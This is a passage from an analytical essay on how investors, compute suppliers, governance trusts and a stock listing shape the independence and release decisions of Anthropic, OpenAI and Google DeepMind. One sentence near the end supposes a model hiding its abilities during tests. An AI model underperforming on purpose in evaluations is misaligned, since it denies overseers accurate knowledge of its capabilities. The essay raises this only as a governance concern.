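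Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that investors supported the company but wanted a settlement that avoided the supply-chain label. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person familiar with the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". The military contract was worth about $200 million, or 1% of annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026). But businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and the label could have led many of them to leave.

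The investors mostly relied on persuasion. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq talked to Anthropic's executives and other shareholders, and some investors contacted people they knew in the Trump administration. Amodei also discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Amazon had the most leverage of the investors known to be involved, because Anthropic used Amazon's cloud for training and classified government work. Nobody has reported that Amazon threatened to withhold computing or money.

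Amazon didn't publicly take Anthropic's side either. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reports that Jassy declined to support Anthropic when the subject came up in a meeting with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. An industry group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia sent the defence department a letter of concern that did not name Anthropic. But one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, so investors' silence is weak evidence that they disagreed with the company.

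Amodei kept both restrictions. The department went ahead with the supply-chain label, and Anthropic challenged it in court. Some investors had already accepted that he could not back down without alienating employees and customers who admired his position. Anthropic also depended on those employees and customers, who seem to have limited its choices in this case more than its shareholders did.

The dispute did not cut off Anthropic's funding. Amazon and Google made their large new funding commitments in April, weeks after these reports. This is good evidence that Anthropic could defy a powerful customer against some of its investors' wishes, but weaker evidence that it could defy a united group of investors, because the reports describe investors asking it to negotiate and be more diplomatic, not demanding that it drop the restrictions.

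### Release dates, safety commitments and lobbying

There is little public evidence that investors changed a lab's release dates or safety commitments. The best examples involve Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with GPT-4 in India in late 2022 before a joint Microsoft-OpenAI safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Microsoft released Bing's chatbot despite OpenAI's warning not to release it too quickly.

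In both cases Microsoft was deciding about its own product. A lab that licenses its model to an investor can therefore lose control over when the public gets the model, and a safety procedure may fail if the investor doesn't follow it. But neither case involves Microsoft persuading OpenAI to release ChatGPT earlier or test it less.

The evidence on lobbying points more towards independence, at least for Anthropic. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law on safety at frontier labs, while trade groups whose members included Amazon and Google opposed the bill. OpenAI's positions have been closer to those of the large technology companies, but it had its own commercial reasons for them.

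The shortage of evidence that investors influenced the labs is only a weak sign that they didn't. Most of what is known about Microsoft's private messages came out because Musk sued OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire alone reviewed more than 200 court documents. No lawsuit has exposed Amazon's or Google's messages with Anthropic on that scale. Microsoft may look like the more intrusive investor partly because a court made its files public.

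Some influence leaves no written record, because a lab may drop a plan if it expects its supplier to object. Influence can also affect the prices a lab pays rather than its decisions. RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (2026) argues that a lab can struggle to keep its profits when a few powerful suppliers, who may also be investors, control its main cost. Outsiders can't test this without the chip prices that Anthropic redacted.

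### Do several rival investors make a lab freer?

Both labs have signed contracts with many suppliers. The table uses contract amounts from Anthropic's filings and totals that AIStockWire published on 14 November 2026. The AIStockWire totals leave out data centre leases.

| Lab and supplier | Contracts | Share of the lab's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **OpenAI** | **$730.4bn** | |
| Oracle | About $300bn | 41% |
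| Microsoft | $250bn | 34% |
| Amazon | $138bn | 19% |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4bn | 6% |
| **Anthropic** | **$671.5bn** | |
| Google, minimum cloud spending | $121.3bn | 18% |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | 18% |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | 16% |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | 7% |
| Others, probably including $125bn to $150bn of capacity on Google's chips | About $275bn | 41% |

OpenAI has since added another supplier. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that the cloud company TensorWave will provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years.

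These are shares of future contracts, not of the chips the labs use today. Microsoft accounts for 34% of OpenAI's contracts, but Cape Fear Advisors calculated that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue had gone to Microsoft. OpenAI has therefore been moving from roughly the 80% case in the example towards the 30% case, which it will reach only when Oracle, Amazon and its other suppliers deliver. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic's range of suppliers gives it more room for error than a smaller lab has. He makes the same distinction between capacity under contract and capacity that has power and permits.

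Anthropic's least secure large supplier may be SpaceXAI, which isn't among its known investors. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic and makes the competing Grok models. According to Zinner, Anthropic expected to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was ready, which was due in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums combined, which Sean calculates average $34 billion a year. SpaceXAI will soon be able to cancel on 90 days' notice, whereas Amazon and Google, which own shares in Anthropic, are bound into the 2030s.

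Rival suppliers help most if a lab can move its work between them quickly. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns tasks to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). This reduces the switching time and the moving cost in the formula. Anthropic is also starting to lease data centre capacity directly from property and power partners, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. That will make it less dependent on the cloud companies, though it still relies on Broadcom to finance its chip rent.

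Having several suppliers gives a lab only limited protection. If every supplier's chips are already in use, a lab that falls out with Google can't simply move to Amazon. Much of the capacity that Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI rent out runs on Nvidia chips, so several cloud contracts can depend on one chip maker. And if Anthropic stopped using Google's cloud, it would still owe the minimum payments.

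Competition between investors seems to have helped the labs when the investors wanted different things. Amazon's interest in selling OpenAI's models weakened Microsoft's exclusivity, and Anthropic could criticise Nvidia while using other companies' chips. Competition helps much less when all the investors want the same thing, and they all gain when the labs grow quickly. When a report in October 2026 put OpenAI's revenue well below an earlier figure, CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6%, AMD's and Broadcom's 5% and Nvidia's 3% that day, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the falls, but stock-market investors have reason to connect the suppliers' prospects with OpenAI's.

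Suppose three suppliers each provide 30% of a lab's computing and all oppose a long pause in releasing new models. If all three cut off the lab in the example, it would lose 90% of its computing at a cost of $15.3 billion, more than if it lost the single 80% supplier. Competition law would probably forbid the suppliers from agreeing on such a threat, but a pause could hold up money from several of them without any agreement. For example, it could make Anthropic miss both Google's revenue targets and AMD's installation milestones, which would hold up money from each.

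Anthropic could afford to lose Google's remaining funding for now, because it is small compared with the money Anthropic can already draw on. By Sean's figures, Anthropic had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, roughly twice the computing and infrastructure bills due over the following year. Those bills are a stronger reason to keep growing than any investor's displeasure, because Anthropic must pay most of them even if it delays a model. OpenAI is probably less free to displease investors, since it is still looking for new money and most of Amazon's investment hasn't arrived.

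The investors' wish for growth is hard to distinguish from the labs' own. The commentator saanyaojha argues in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun* that Anthropic needed more computing because its usage had grown 80-fold in a year, and that the cloud companies were taking advantage of growth they could already see. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company won't slow down on its own and thinks a slowdown has to cover the whole industry. Anthropic's stated reason is competition. Google and Meta, which fund their AI labs from their own profits, have also released new models quickly, so a lab whose suppliers own no shares in it wouldn't necessarily move more slowly.

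But the suppliers' money helped create that competition. Without Microsoft's investment and data centres, OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-4 when it did, and Google would have had less reason to hurry. Nadella testified that nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI at the time.

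## What do the labs' own governance structures protect?

A lab whose founders, suppliers and shareholders all want growth will slow down only if someone else can require it to. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to set up such a check. Each is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider more than profit. Each also gives a separate body power over its board, a trust at Anthropic and a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI.

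### What directors may weigh, and who can sue them

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

Suppose a new model would earn $3 billion in six months, but testers think it could help someone attack a power grid. An ordinary company's board could justify a delay by arguing that a disaster would eventually hurt shareholders, while a public benefit corporation's board can delay the model simply because other people might be harmed. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* uses the decision of whether to deploy an AI system as an example of this freedom. But the board could also weigh the benefits to users and release the model.

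Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance, so a member of the public harmed by a model could not. The shareholders must own 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, according to SoftwareSeni's *Can AI governance survive the public markets*. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, so Amazon and Google qualify easily, even without voting rights.

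Delaware law also protects directors who were well informed and had no personal interest in a decision, unless no sensible person could have approved it. A suit to force or prevent a release would therefore probably fail, so whether the release happens depends mostly on who chooses the directors. Anthropic gives a similar reason for adding its trust, since it did not think the legal form was enough by itself.

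### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has five classes of stock. The table is based on Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
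| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly suppliers, plus Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote |

The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and one seat was empty when the company listed. The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors by majority vote. Zinner notes that they must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, which Nasdaq normally requires to be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over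 the board makes it a "controlled company". The notice gives Amodei, a founder, a chance to comment on who will oversee the company, but not a veto.

Just before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the trust as able to block major decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the filing denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management, so any power to block decisions must work mainly through the trust's directors. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of some steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust's directors could then try to stop the transfer.

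The trust has not always held its board majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, because one director had resigned in May and it had not replaced him. This left the board split three to three between the trust's directors and the others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees may not have expected a close vote, since they left the seat empty for five months.

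The founders have much more voting power than their investment alone would give them. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing, and the founders' combined shares make up about 13% of Anthropic's stock after the listing. If they give away 80% of these shares, as they have pledged, they will own less than 3% of the company but still control 50.1% of the general vote. Issuing more stock doesn't reduce their 50.1% voting share. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes two charities' shares.

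### What could end founder control or the trust

Founder control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in their holding company. A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the holding company votes. If a majority of the founders can't agree on a vote, their votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes do too, and public investors in effect decide the result.

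After the founders' share disappears, Class A holders will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four. Directors will also serve staggered three-year terms, so a new investor would need several annual elections to win even those three seats.

The trust has no expiry date, but its power can change. The trust's lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. Under the charter, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so loops inferred that the stockholders' override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

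The listing changed who can override the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can now do so together. Employees' Class E shares exist for such votes, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them in September as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. In a general vote, public investors can't outvote the founders' 50.1%, and the suppliers' shares don't count. Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, has a title that describes the earlier structure better than this one.

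Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to an owner with no commitment to its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the new owner would choose four of the seven directors who interpret them.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has wider powers than Anthropic's trust because it can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, made this power a condition of not opposing the October 2025 recapitalisation. They also have legal power to protect the Foundation's charitable purpose, whereas Anthropic's trust has no public enforcer.

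The conditions also cover safety. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Under Delaware's terms, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation can ordinarily balance safety against profit.

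When the recapitalisation took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist and the safety committee's chair. The Delaware conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, shortly before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote. He had earlier been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

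The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI, whereas Anthropic's trust has none in Anthropic. The Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI after the recapitalisation, and its stake would have fallen to about 22% after the $122 billion round unless it received more shares. A 22% stake is worth about $190 billion at the March valuation. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would have about $19 billion less for its charitable work, so a director could sincerely believe that releasing the model was better for the Foundation's mission.

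### Three tests

The table applies each structure to a different kind of pressure. It includes Google DeepMind, the AI lab that Google owns outright, for comparison.

| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An investor seeks a board majority | Stops it | Stops it | Google already has full control |
| A supplier threatens to withhold computing | Lets the board refuse, but provides no chips | Lets the board refuse, but provides no chips | The main supplier is the owner |
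| Shareholders demand a faster release | Stops a vote, but not pressure through the share price | Stops a vote; the safety committee can also halt the release | Google decides |

The clearest protection in either lab's structure is that investors can't choose a board majority on their own. If Amazon bought every Class A share of Anthropic on the market, it would have 49.9% of the general vote. The founders would still fill all three general seats, and Amazon would have no say over the four seats the trust fills. Microsoft can't choose any OpenAI director unless the Foundation agrees. An investor could still try to persuade the trustees or the Foundation's directors.

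The right to choose directors may still not be enough. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but couldn't make the dismissal last, and giving the Foundation the same right today doesn't remove that weakness.

The labs' governance structures can make them more willing to refuse a supplier's demands, but do little to limit the harm if the supplier then cuts off their computing power. If Google threatened to delay chips unless Anthropic dropped a product, the trust's directors could refuse, and the law would let them accept a lower profit to protect the mission. Anthropic would then have to rely on its contracts, its other suppliers and its cash. OpenAI's safety committee could halt a release, but it couldn't make Microsoft or Amazon deliver chips.

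Shareholders who want either lab to release models sooner can't replace its board, and a lawsuit would be unlikely to succeed. It is less clear who inside the labs would insist on a delay. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus leaving release decisions to the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

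OpenAI's rules are more explicit. After an internal group assesses a model, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release, and the Foundation's safety committee can intervene. The committee's power to halt a release is the only one in the table meant to constrain management as well as investors. To use it, though, the committee has to learn about a problem in time and be willing to overrule Altman.

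### Would the trust or the Foundation use its powers?

Critics disagree about whether the trust is too weak or too strong. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which predates the listing, argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, and that stockholders might be able to overrule or abolish it under terms outsiders couldn't read.

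Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry more about what such guardians might do. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept selling in the territory. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They think this risk can explain why Anthropic gave a supermajority of investors a "kill switch" for its trust.

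The trust's lawyers also defended the override as a safeguard for stockholders in what they called a modest experiment. They argued that the required majority should rise because a stronger commitment to the mission would matter more as the technology became more powerful. Protecting stockholders is a sensible reason for an override, but it doesn't answer AI Lab Watch's complaint that the trust had not proved it could resist them.

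The Ben & Jerry's case is an imperfect guide because Unilever owned the whole company and could sell the disputed business without the guardians' agreement, whereas Anthropic has no parent company. Anthropic's founders are closer to Unilever's position because they run the company and can overrule the trust if employees support them. The new structure therefore addresses much of AI Lab Watch's concern about outside investors but gives the trust little protection from the founders.

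The founders also helped select the first trustees. Frazier said this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security.

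Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees seem well qualified to notice a reckless deal or a national security problem. They may find it harder to challenge Anthropic's researchers on whether a model is hiding its abilities during tests. OpenAI's Foundation now has two directors, Kolter and Christiano, with the technical background to question researchers on this.

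But Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, doubts that directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards can ignore the prospect of profit. She considers the 2025 conditions better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, but says outsiders can't easily judge how well the arrangement works because OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about it.

Neither body has publicly blocked a release. That could mean that management has never proposed anything the bodies thought dangerous, or that the bodies are reluctant to object. It would help if the labs published the trust's agreements and a record of any releases that either body delayed. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, go further and propose legally requiring AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Both labs already have one, but such a law would stop them from abolishing it.

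### What Google DeepMind shows about independence

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more autonomy, possibly through a nonprofit-like structure, and that Google had turned them down. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, although DeepMind's founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of the sale.

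DeepMind's managers could object or resign, but they had no board or trust of their own that could refuse their parent company's instructions. Independence let Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves, but it didn't determine what they decided. OpenAI, which had no parent company to instruct it, removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department's terms in 2026 and accept the consequences.

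Google DeepMind is safer in one respect. Google pays for its computing, so the lab doesn't have to sign fixed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars or find new investors to pay for them. It still has to compete for chips inside Google with paying customers, including Anthropic, and can't move its work to Amazon if it doesn't get enough.

Founder control didn't protect Google from competitive pressure. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at its parent, Alphabet, so public shareholders can't force it to release models faster. Google still hurried to release a chatbot after ChatGPT appeared, because a competitor was threatening its main business.

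### Does a listing replace one dependence with another?

Anthropic's listing made it less dependent on suppliers for money. It sold 1.127 billion Class A shares for $93.5 billion, including a small number on behalf of existing holders. Suppliers bought another $26 billion privately, about 22% of the combined total. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to selling shareholders. That money, plus the cash, investments and unused credit it had at the end of September, comes to roughly $264 billion, nearly four times the $70.7 billion of commitments due over the following year.

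Anthropic now needs public investors' approval because, although they can't vote out the board, they can sell their shares. A lower share price would reduce the money raised from future stock sales and the value of employees' shares, which could make it harder to keep researchers. At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. Even after the founders give away 80%, a 10% fall would cost each of them about $400 million. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic goes public* that the company used to choose when to account for itself and must now report to investors every quarter. If Anthropic delays an important model, investors may see the effect on revenue within three months.

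In their letter in the prospectus, the founders tell investors that Anthropic may move more slowly than it could if that makes its systems safer, even if it loses ground to competitors. They give the example of a model they first held back because of its hacking abilities. The letter makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that Anthropic misled them, though it doesn't promise that the company will slow down. Mowshowitz thinks the filing as a whole plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

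Founder control doesn't seem to put investors off. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founder control may not be the cause, since these companies may have been stronger to begin with, but the figures suggest that Anthropic can raise money without giving investors control.

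The listing may also bring suppliers' and public investors' interests closer together. With a daily market price for Anthropic's stock, Amazon's quarterly profit will probably rise and fall with it, so a disappointing quarter at Anthropic could also hurt Amazon's results. Anthropic still depends on its suppliers for computing, and it faces a new source of pressure to grow.

OpenAI would probably face more pressure after a listing, because it needs new money more. The Foundation could still choose the directors, as long as the attorneys general's conditions stayed in force. But if OpenAI had to sell more stock to pay for its computing, a fall in the share price after a safety delay would immediately make that computing harder to afford.
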